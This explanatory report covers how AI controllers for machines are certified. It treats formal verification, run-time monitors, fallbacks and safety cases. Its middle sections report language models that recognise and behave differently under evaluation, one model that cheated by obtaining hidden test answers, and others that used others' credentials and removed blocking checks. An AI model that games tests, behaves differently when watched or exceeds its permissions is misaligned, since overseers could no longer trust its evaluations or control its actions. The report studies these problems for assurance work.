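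The Volkswagen pattern is the more dangerous one for an approval. If a controller acts safely whenever it treats the situation as a test, and it does so in 95% of test hours and mistakenly in 10% of service hours, dangerous acts can occur in the remaining 5% of test hours and 90% of service hours. The rate in service is then 18 times the rate in the test. Three million test hours without a failure would seem to support a claim of one failure per million hours, but the record would be consistent with 18 failures per million hours in service.

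### Evaluation awareness in language models

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, shown in its reasoning or behaviour, that it is being tested. Researchers have measured it mainly in large language models, including agents that use software tools to complete long tasks.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which came from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers beat its predecessors. The study did not test whether models would consider the question unprompted.

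Many AI systems behave differently when they are tested. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, have studied how reasoning about tests and graders develops. *EvalDetectBench* reports that this reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 model from training aimed only at capability. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that it was more common late in o3's reinforcement learning than early on. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic found that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned being tested in about 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

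Counting these remarks understates how often models recognize tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the safety document published with the model) describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". An earlier card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported that the new model made fewer such remarks than the previous one, but also gave evidence that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. A developer could therefore reduce the remarks without making the model less able to recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has refused to issue an alignment assessment because a model remarked so often on being tested.

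Recognising a test matters for certification only if it changes how a system behaves, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test with the same models in similar real programming work. The test checked whether an agent heeds a warning it comes across during a task. All six did worse in the test than in the real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

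The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. Models that correctly inferred that it was about heeding warnings succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. Those that took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because they treated the warning itself as the trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were being evaluated, the success rate did not change significantly. Stating the right purpose raised it substantially, and stating the wrong one lowered it substantially. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so the exact size of the gap in results between the two is uncertain.

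A small outside experiment found the opposite effect in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered a single task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But a drop as large as Fable 5.2's in a safety test would badly mislead an assessor.

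Developers' own documents do not settle how awareness of a test changes a system's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The system card gives little indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would have been in real use, and without knowing that, nobody can correct the score.

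### When the score itself is unreliable

A model can also get a good result by exploiting the way a test is scored. In June 2026, METR (2026), a US organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task rules out. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem.

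| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The same attempts by the same model therefore gave results that differed by a factor of more than 20. METR considered none of the figures robust. Even the lowest figure depends on how much of the cheating METR noticed, since undetected cheating counts as success.

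METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. A later model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, METR says, since training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR says that traditional testing before release cannot distinguish a model that has learned to avoid detection from one that has really improved. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

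### Which controllers this concerns

Very little of this applies to the runway network described earlier. It turns one small image into two numbers, keeps no memory of the previous image, and receives no text from which to infer a purpose. Its training labels give the same correct angle whether or not anyone is testing. It may still do better on simulated images than on real ones, but that would be an ordinary failure to generalise.

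Even a small controller is more suspect when it has been trained by trial and error. If a crane's sway sensor does not register very fast swings, training can favour those swings, and the controller will score well even though it has no representation of a test. Engineers can check for this by measuring the sway with a second, independent sensor. The findings on language models become relevant when the controller contains a large model that handles instructions, images and context.

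Such controllers already exist. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2, a model trained on web text and images as well as robot data, controlled a real robot arm in about 6,000 trials. In 2024, the British company Wayve reported public-road tests of a driving model that combines vision, language and steering. In 2025, the US robot maker Figure described a humanoid in which a large model interprets the scene and the spoken request several times a second, and a much smaller network turns the result into joint movements 200 times a second. In an early trial for building equipment, GPT-4 set the heating and cooling in a simulation. These are mostly the developers' own accounts, and none amounts to certification.

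*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the large models increasingly included in vehicles, drones and robots should help to describe the scene or propose plans, but should not control the equipment directly. Software that engineers can check would sit between the model and the motors. A model that recognised a test could still propose a different plan, but it could not issue a command outside the limits that the checked software enforces.

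The measurements of evaluation awareness above come from conversations and software tasks, so they don't show how often a model controlling a robot or a car would detect that it is being tested. But the cues on a test site are at least as obvious. A model that can describe a street scene can presumably also recognize a foam pedestrian, a row of cones and an engineer holding an emergency stop.

### What each remedy would miss

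Unannounced tests work best against a company that tunes its product to a known procedure. An authority can buy a car anonymously, choose its own route and tell nobody the date. This would probably have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating years earlier. Unannounced tests are much less effective against a model that recognises a test from its contents, because a foam pedestrian looks the same whether or not the test was announced.

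Testers can address those cues by making tests indistinguishable from service. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes having new models continue real conversations, with identifying details removed, while another model simulates the responses of software tools. Inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal the test, and a setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic also treats realism as a partial remedy. An authority could use a benchmark like that of Li and colleagues to check how easily models spot a given test, but a model might score poorly only because it was asked the wrong question.

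For physical equipment, the most realistic test is to put instruments on machines in ordinary service, as the West Virginia researchers did. This method cannot cover emergencies that are too dangerous to stage in service, such as a camera failure in the runway system of an airliner full of passengers. Those emergencies have to be tested under conditions that the system can recognise as a test.

Analysts can measure the gap directly by comparing test logs with service logs. For the runway system, they could match landings by wind, light and surface, then compare how far the aircraft strayed from the centre line. If they found a difference, they would still not know whether the system had recognised the test or an unrecorded condition, such as a dirty lens, had affected it. Finding no difference is weak evidence about rare failures. If a fault appears once in 100,000 service landings and never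 in tests, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 landings of each kind. OpenAI says that monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done next. The comparison also requires service data, so it comes too late for the first approval unless a limited trial precedes it.

OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors. The agents repeatedly change a task to find conditions under which a model misbehaves, and have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their work. As with adaptive stress testing, failing to find misbehavior is weak evidence of safety.

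Inspecting a model's internals could in principle show whether it distinguishes tests from service. In Volkswagen's case, an inspector with the source code could have looked for the second calibration. A neural network has no equivalent code to read, so researchers look for patterns in its internal activity that differ between test and service. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found such a distinction in every model it examined, which shows that the models contain this information but not that they act on it.

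Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence. In an experiment summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Anthropic tried a similar adjustment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model became more likely to misbehave in some of the tests. In the first experiment, the researchers knew what to look for because they had trained it into the model. An inspector of a commercial controller would not know, and could miss a cue that the model represents differently or disturb an unrelated ability while suppressing the cue. The method also requires access to the weights, which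 an applicant may refuse to give to anyone but the authority.

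## Proofs and run-time safeguards

A test result depends on which inputs the testers chose and, for some systems, on whether the system detects that it is being tested. Engineers can reduce this dependence by proving that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a region, including untested ones. They can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and build a simpler device that overrides it before a mistake causes harm.

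### How a verifier proves a property

Formal verification starts with a property, which sets a limit on the outputs for a region of inputs. A program called a verifier then looks for either a proof that the limit holds throughout the region or a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the limit. If the verifier runs out of time before finding either, engineers still don't know whether the property holds.

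Many networks consist mainly of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains its method with a network that has only two. One unit receives the input x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

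1. The verifier bounds each unit separately. Each can output anything from 0 to 1.
2. It adds the bounds and gets a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove the property. The bound is loose because the two units can never both output 1.
3. It splits the region at x = 0. When x is positive the second unit outputs 0, and when x is negative the first does, so the sum is at most 1 in each half.
4. Both halves stay below 1.5, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many values of x.

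If the engineer had asked for a limit of 0.8, the verifier would have returned a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

Splitting takes a lot of computation because each unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could need 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by tightening the bounds first, since a unit whose input is always positive or always negative needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled the rest. They proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can become impractically slow in the worst case.

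### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It used a table of advice that took up more than 2 gigabytes, which researchers replaced with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. It receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

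Engineers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still make errors in situations that fell between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties and tried to prove that the system satisfied them.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 time-outs |
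| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | 84 proofs |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Time-out |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the new advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
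| Four other properties about consistent advice | 1 for each property | 4 proofs |

The proofs of the first property took about 110 hours of computing. Computing time rose steeply with the size of the region. In a separate check of whether small input changes could alter the advice, one proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by 0.01, and 4 hours when each could change by 0.1.

Engineers later judged the behaviour in the 35 counterexamples acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may continue to advise it when the other aircraft is far away. The property was too strict. The counterexample to the "weak left" property showed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had also shown a discrepancy there, and the team planned to retrain the network.

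Verifiers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 186 questions about the same 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools answered every question, usually in a few seconds, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors, which compute bounds for many cases at once.

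### What verifiers can handle now

The competition also shows how far these methods have spread beyond collision avoidance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The table gives results for the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, whose development is led by a team at the University of Illinois.

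| Networks | Type | Number of weights | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part, from Collins Aerospace | Convolutional | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Classifier for small photographs | Convolutional, with shortcuts between layers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16, a classifier for larger photographs | Convolutional | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
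| Traffic sign classifiers | Convolutional, mostly with weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | Transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG16 questions ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 values in the image. When the permitted change is small, most units stay on one side of zero and need no splitting. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify because they combine their inputs through several kinds of curved function, which simple bounds fit loosely. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Models that control robots from images and instructions can have billions of weights, far more than any network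 in the competition.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. These proofs are hard to check because the designers of that set had removed most images with known counterexamples, which left other tools little chance of exposing a false proof. ACT received ten penalties elsewhere in the competition.

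An applicant that replaced tests with proofs would have to show that its verifier was reliable. The competition's organisers want verifiers eventually to write out each proof so that a separate program can check it. An engineer could then examine that program instead of the whole verifier. This would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months using an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck came second in the main track without a penalty.

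Rounding is another source of error, because verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. In 2026, a counterexample that broke the output limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earned full points, but it could not overturn another tool's proof. When an output is close to a limit, whether it breaks the limit may depend on the computer. Engineers should therefore verify the converted model that will run on the aircraft, and leave a margin larger than any rounding error.

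### What a proof leaves open

Proofs are most useful when a network has a few inputs with clear meanings. ACAS Xu's networks have five inputs, so a region can include every permitted distance, angle and speed. A proof over that region holds for every combination of these values, in testing or in service, including rare ones that testers would probably never reach.

The runway network is small enough for a modern verifier, but the property to be proved is hard to specify. An engineer would like to prove that the estimated angle is within half a degree of the truth for every image of a runway. That requires a mathematical description of every such image, which nobody has. Engineers usually prove a robustness property instead, which says that if no pixel in a given image changes by more than 1/255 of full brightness, the estimate moves by less than half a degree. Each proof covers only tiny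 changes to one image, so a thousand proofs for morning images would still cover no night image. A network that always answered zero would also satisfy this property, so the applicant has to show separately that the estimates for the original images are right.

Making classifiers robust also reduces their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include classifiers trained to make proofs easier. One was right on 84% of a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the winning verifier could prove that it stayed right on 66% of the set when each pixel changed by up to 2/255. The corresponding classifier for changes of up to 8/255 was right on 57%, with proofs for 35%.

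Engineers can prove something closer to the property they want by placing an image generator in front of the network. One set of competition problems does this for a controller that taxis an aircraft using a camera. The generator produces the controller's images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so engineers can state the property in terms of position and heading. Nine tools solved all 60 problems in the set. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and two numbers can't represent every kind of weather, paint and asphalt.

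A proof about the network also doesn't cover errors in its inputs. If a position broadcast is wrong by 500 metres, the collision-avoidance network may give advice that is correct for the reported position but not for the actual one. Even with accurate inputs, correct advice doesn't prove that the aircraft will miss each other. That depends on how quickly they turn and whether they follow the advice. Katz and colleagues left the proof that the aircraft will not collide to later work.

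To include the machine's motion in the proof, engineers need a model of that motion. The 2026 competition had 80 questions about whether a controller keeps a small drone stable, and two tools answered them all. Those questions represented the drone with a small neural network trained to approximate the physics of flight. The real drone could still become unstable because of something the approximation omits, such as a gust or a bent propeller.

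### Simplex and ASTM F3269

A device that checks the machine's actual state can catch some of the errors that a proof does not rule out. The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001. In this design, an advanced controller runs the machine most of the time, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller when the machine approaches an unsafe state.

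ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269, an aviation practice based on this idea, in 2017. It at first covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The table shows what its parts would be on an automated factory truck.

| Part in Simplex | Part in F3269 | On the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | Complex function | A network that steers and sets the speed |
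| Decision module | Safety monitor and switch | A laser scanner that measures the distance ahead, and a relay that cuts off the network's commands |
| Baseline controller | Recovery function | Full braking |

The switching rule has to act while the fallback can still prevent the accident. Suppose the truck is moving towards a person at 5 metres per second and can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared. It stops in 5 metres once the brakes take hold. But the monitor checks the distance only ten times a second, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to act. The network might therefore accelerate the truck at 2 metres per second squared for up to 0.4 seconds. In that time the truck would cover 2.2 metres and reach 5.8 metres per second, and it would then need another 6.7 metres to stop. So the monitor has to act while the person is at least 8.9 metres away.

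*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes between admissible and recoverable states. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from there on. If a truck is six metres from a person and can no longer stop in time, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anyone, but it isn't recoverable. The monitor has to switch to the fallback controller before the machine leaves the recoverable states, with a margin for how far the machine could move between checks.

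The calculation also assumes a dry floor. If a wet floor halved the braking force, the truck would need 15.6 metres to stop, and a monitor set to 8.9 metres would act too late. Run-time safeguards therefore have their own operating conditions, and an unlisted condition can make both the safeguard and the network fail.

An aircraft's recoverable states depend on height, speed, attitude and wind, so no single distance is enough. Zheng and colleagues describe monitors that calculate, during operation, where the machine could go next and whether the fallback could still keep it safe. The calculation has to finish before the next command takes effect. If it doesn't, the cautious response is to switch to the fallback, so a slow computer causes unnecessary takeovers.

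The fallback doesn't have to perform as well as the AI controller. Full braking, for example, is inefficient in a factory but easy to analyse. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a school of thought that concentrates verification on the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback, so that authorities can approve an advanced controller that couldn't meet current standards alone. For the runway system, a company might certify those parts to level A and ask for less evidence about the network. The fallback could drift from the centre line as long as it kept the aircraft on the asphalt. It would still need to measure the aircraft's position without the network, perhaps using satellite navigation and motion sensors.

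Sometimes engineers have no fallback they can prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) describes a design in which the fallback also comes from an unverified controller. A decision module checks each proposed plan before relying on it and keeps the last plan that passed. If the next proposal fails the check, the machine follows the saved plan. In simulation, this kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks flying them sometimes issued unsafe commands. The guarantee depends on the equations the module uses to predict each aircraft's motion.

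After the fallback controller takes over, the system also needs a rule for returning control to the network. In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently, so every false alarm could leave a truck stationary. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to return control and to retrain the network during operation after it has proposed an unsafe command. Returning control is compatible with certification if the rule prevents rapid switching between the network and the fallback. Retraining in service would bring back the difficulty of approving a network that keeps changing.

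### When the controller and monitor fail together

The safety benefit of a monitor depends on how often it fails at the same time as the controller. Suppose an AI controller issues one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe command in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the rate of undetected unsafe commands is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 per million hours.

Now suppose that 5% of the unsafe commands have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun when both use cameras. The monitor misses all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest:

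1/1,000 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 1/1,000) ≈ 51 per million hours.

Improving the monitor barely changes this rate. If it missed only one in a million of the other commands, the rate would still be 50 per million hours.

To bring the rate below two per million hours, the engineers would have to keep shared causes below about 0.1% of unsafe commands. The failure-free bound requires about 3,000 unsafe commands, none with a shared cause, to demonstrate this. At one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, producing that many would take 3 million hours. Running the whole system for the same 3 million hours without an undetected unsafe command would support a claim of one per million hours. Adding a monitor makes the machine safer, but it therefore doesn't shorten the test unless the engineers can justify independence another way.

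Engineers could inject 3,000 unsafe commands in an afternoon. This is a good test of whether the monitor recognises a dangerous command and reacts in time, but it doesn't reproduce what would cause such a command in service. A team that injects commands on a clear day, for example, won't discover a problem caused by low sun.

The alternative is to build the monitor differently. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical operations, cites Liu and Ma's finding that, in nuclear plants, the main common-cause concern with digital controls is software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence against such faults is design diversity. On the factory truck, a laser scanner with its own power supply and a short conventional program shares little with a camera and a neural network. The two systems might still share a mistaken requirement. If both design teams assumed a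 dry floor, the network would drive too fast on a wet one and the monitor would brake too late.

A monitor also can't enforce a limit that no one has specified. To catch a port crane lowering a container into the wrong bay, the monitor would need to locate the trailer independently.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check the network's input instead of its output. They compare each new image with the training data and reject it if it looks too different. Engineers don't need to know the correct answer for an image to use this method. However, the monitor can accept familiar-looking images that the network gets wrong and reject strange ones that it would get right.

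*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) reports measurements for SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. When radar detects an object ahead, a network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and rebuild the training images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the system rejects images that are badly rebuilt.

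The team was particularly worried about the system braking for something that isn't a pedestrian. A driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but has almost no chance of counteracting a sudden emergency stop. The requirement was therefore at most 0.1% false detections per image within 80 metres. The table shows the results for the 105,588 test images in that range.

| | Network alone | With the autoencoder |
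|---|---|---|
| False detections | 444 (0.42%) | 13 (0.012%) |
| Missed pedestrians | 173 | 193 |

The autoencoder removed 97% of the false detections, so the system met its requirement. The remaining 13 came from images that did contain a pedestrian, so braking might have been right, but the network had marked the pedestrian's position too inaccurately for the detection to count as correct.

In return, the system rejected 20 pedestrians that the network had detected. That is only about one in 5,000, but all 20 were within 50 metres of the car, where it has the least time to correct a mistake.

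The misses also came in clusters. If each image had an independent 0.17% chance of a miss, about 0.003% of five-image sequences would contain more than one miss. The team measured 0.24%, about 80 times as many. At ten images a second, an occasional miss matters little because the next image can trigger the brakes, but several in a row delay braking.

These results are encouraging for an easy version of the problem. The unfamiliar objects were simple shapes such as cones and spheres, and the images came from the same simulator as the training data. A harder test would include pedestrians who look unlike those in the training data, such as a person in a wheelchair or a bulky costume. The autoencoder might reject these images as unfamiliar, in which case the car wouldn't brake. The team left images of children out of both the training data and this test, and saved them for a later check.

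The right response to an unfamiliar input depends on the machine. SMIRK ignores the image and leaves the driver in charge. A driverless car would usually need to slow down, because it might hit an object it ignored.

A monitor can also reject too many valid inputs. The kernel method that Christensen and colleagues used to derive an ODD from records could also serve as an input monitor for collision-avoidance networks. It accepted few points in the forbidden region, but it rejected about half of the valid test points. The rejection rate in service would probably be lower if real encounters resembled the recorded ones. Even so, pilots would have little reason to keep a system that was often unavailable.

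A monitor with a low error rate can still raise many false alarms if it checks often. One that examines ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000 will raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. Requiring three bad images in a row would remove most isolated alarms, but the system would react to a real problem 0.2 seconds later.

### When stopping is not safe

The simplest fallback is to stop. This works well for a factory press and usually for a train, but not for a train on fire in a tunnel. An aircraft in flight can't stop at all. A car can stop almost anywhere, but it is a hazard if it stops on a level crossing or in a fast lane. A nuclear reactor still produces roughly 6% of its full heat immediately after shutdown, so its cooling has to continue.

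The runway system falls between these cases. An aircraft that touches down at 60 metres per second and slows by 2.5 metres per second each second takes 24 seconds to stop. If it touches down pointing three degrees away from the centre line, it drifts sideways at about 3 metres per second, and its nose reaches the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway in about seven seconds. Shutting down the steering and braking would therefore not be a safe fallback. Another controller has to steer until the aircraft is slow enough to leave the runway without serious harm.

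The same applies to any machine that must keep operating after a failure. Its fallback needs working sensors, power and actuators, and has to handle whatever conditions caused the AI controller to fail. As the fallback becomes more capable, it also becomes more complex and harder to verify. A company can limit this problem by giving the fallback a short, narrow task. A drone might only have to reach one of several landing sites that engineers chose before the flight, and a ship might only have to hold its position in open water.

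Those limits also restrict where the AI controller may fly the drone. If the drone's fallback can fly for two minutes at 10 metres per second, the drone must stay within 1,200 metres of a landing site, and closer in a headwind. Otherwise the drone could be flying perfectly but already be too far from a landing site for the fallback to reach it.

### Handing control to a person

Many designs use a human as the fallback because people can handle situations that no engineer listed. But they have to notice the problem, understand it and choose an action, which takes longer if their attention has lapsed during a long period of supervision. In the runway example, a pilot would have less than seven seconds to do all this, less than the Boeing test pilot took to respond to unwanted stabiliser movement.

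Rules for automated driving partly reflect this. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a stopping manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in that time and has to drive safely throughout. The driver is therefore a fallback only for problems that the car can predict, and the car needs another fallback for sudden failures.

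The person and the machine can also fail for the same reason. Low sun that blinds a camera may blind the driver too. On the Air France flight that crashed in 2009, the autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots took over with the same unreliable readings. If engineers multiply the machine's failure rate by the human's, they underestimate how often both fail. When 5% of failures have a common cause, the error is as large as it would be with an electronic monitor.

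A remote operator has even less information. The Waymo assistant in Michigan who was asked about a school bus in Texas had to judge the scene from what the car transmitted. If a network failure or a dirty camera is part of the problem, the operator may receive a poor picture or none, so the car needs a fallback that works without a connection.

Engineers can make a handover safer by having an automatic fallback run before the person takes control. If a simple controller can hold the machine steady for 30 seconds, the person has time to read the warnings and look around before taking over. The engineers then have to include those 30 seconds when they calculate which states are recoverable, and the monitor has to switch earlier to allow for them.

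## The safety case, the approval and the period after it

After a company has proved some properties of a network, tested others and added a monitor, someone must still decide whether the machine is safe enough. A safety case informs that decision with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations in 1992, four years after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people.

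A safety case contains claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, describes the argument as an account of why the evidence is complete enough to support the claims. Engineers can collect many test reports, proofs and signed checklists without ever explaining why this evidence is sufficient, but they have to explain it in the argument.

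### A safety case for a factory truck

In the automated factory truck from the discussion of monitors, a neural network steers at up to 5 metres per second, and a laser scanner cuts off the network and applies the brakes if a person is within 8.9 metres. The company's top claim is that, in the main hall, the truck will hit a person less than once per million operating hours, and three other claims support it.

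| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network gives a dangerous command less than once per 1,000 hours | 3,000 supervised hours in the hall without one |
| The scanner and brakes deal with at least 999 in 1,000 dangerous commands | 3,000 dangerous commands injected on a test course, all stopped in time |
| Whatever misleads the network does not also defeat the scanner or the brakes | Separate power supplies, different sensors, and an engineer's analysis of possible shared causes |

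The figures in the first two claims can be multiplied only if the third claim holds. The result is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one collision per million hours. The first two claims each have 95% statistical confidence, so in the worst case the confidence that both are true is 90%. The third claim has no such confidence level because it depends on an engineer's judgement.

Now suppose a reviewer points out that forklifts bring rain in through the loading door. Engineers call an objection of this kind a defeater. The company ran every test on a dry floor. On a wet floor with half the braking force, the scanner acts too late, and the network, trained on images of a dry hall, doesn't slow down. If the floor is wet for 1% of operating hours and every dangerous command then ends in a collision, wet floors alone cause

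0.01 × 1/1,000 = 10 collisions per million hours,

which is ten times the limit in the top claim. The company can't answer this with more dry test hours. It could limit the truck to 3.4 metres per second, at which it would stop within about 8.6 metres even on the wet floor, or narrow the ODD to a dry hall and show how it will keep the floor dry. Either way, the case changes, and so does what the customer may do with the truck.

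All the evidence in the table was accurate. The fault was an assumption that wasn't in the table, and the reviewer could look for it because the argument was written down.

### What AMLAS and UL 4600 require

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of the safety case that covers the learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages, shown here for the truck.

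1. Engineers take a safety requirement from the hazard analysis of the whole truck and decide what the network must contribute to meeting it.
2. They turn this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness, such as detecting a person at 12 metres in any lighting that occurs in the hall.
3. They specify the data and justify them as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They keep one set of data away from the developers for verification.
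4. The developers train the model and record the reasons for their choices.
5. Other people check the model against the requirements, using the data that the developers never had.
6. Engineers install the model in the truck, test it there and show how the truck copes when an output is wrong or an assumption fails.

AMLAS supplies an argument pattern for each stage, a template with blanks for the project's claims and evidence. The team that built SMIRK, the research system that brakes for pedestrians, followed AMLAS and published its complete safety case, so outsiders could find weaknesses such as the 20 nearby pedestrians that the input monitor rejected. AMLAS does not set an acceptable error rate, and it was designed mainly for models that developers train offline on labelled examples.

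UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, applies to vehicles and other machines that operate without human supervision. It covers the whole product over its whole life. The developer must write a safety case, and someone independent of the development team must assess it. The standard lists many hazards, faults and bad practices that the case has to address, though the developer can leave out some items if it gives a reason. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a technology, a test or a maximum accident rate.

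UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds attached to particular claims. For the truck, one indicator could be how often the scanner stops a dangerous command. If 20 trucks run a total of 8,000 hours in a month, the first claim allows about eight such stops. If the company counts 30, the claim is almost certainly false, even though nobody has been hurt.

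Like a checklist, these lists help prevent omissions. But each item needs an argument specific to the product, and the developer can't close it just by filing a document of the right type.

### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle rules, adopted two documents that make the safety case central to approving self-driving vehicles. They cover automation levels 3 to 5. At level 5, a vehicle can drive itself anywhere a person could. The documents share most of their technical content but have different legal effects because they belong to different treaties.

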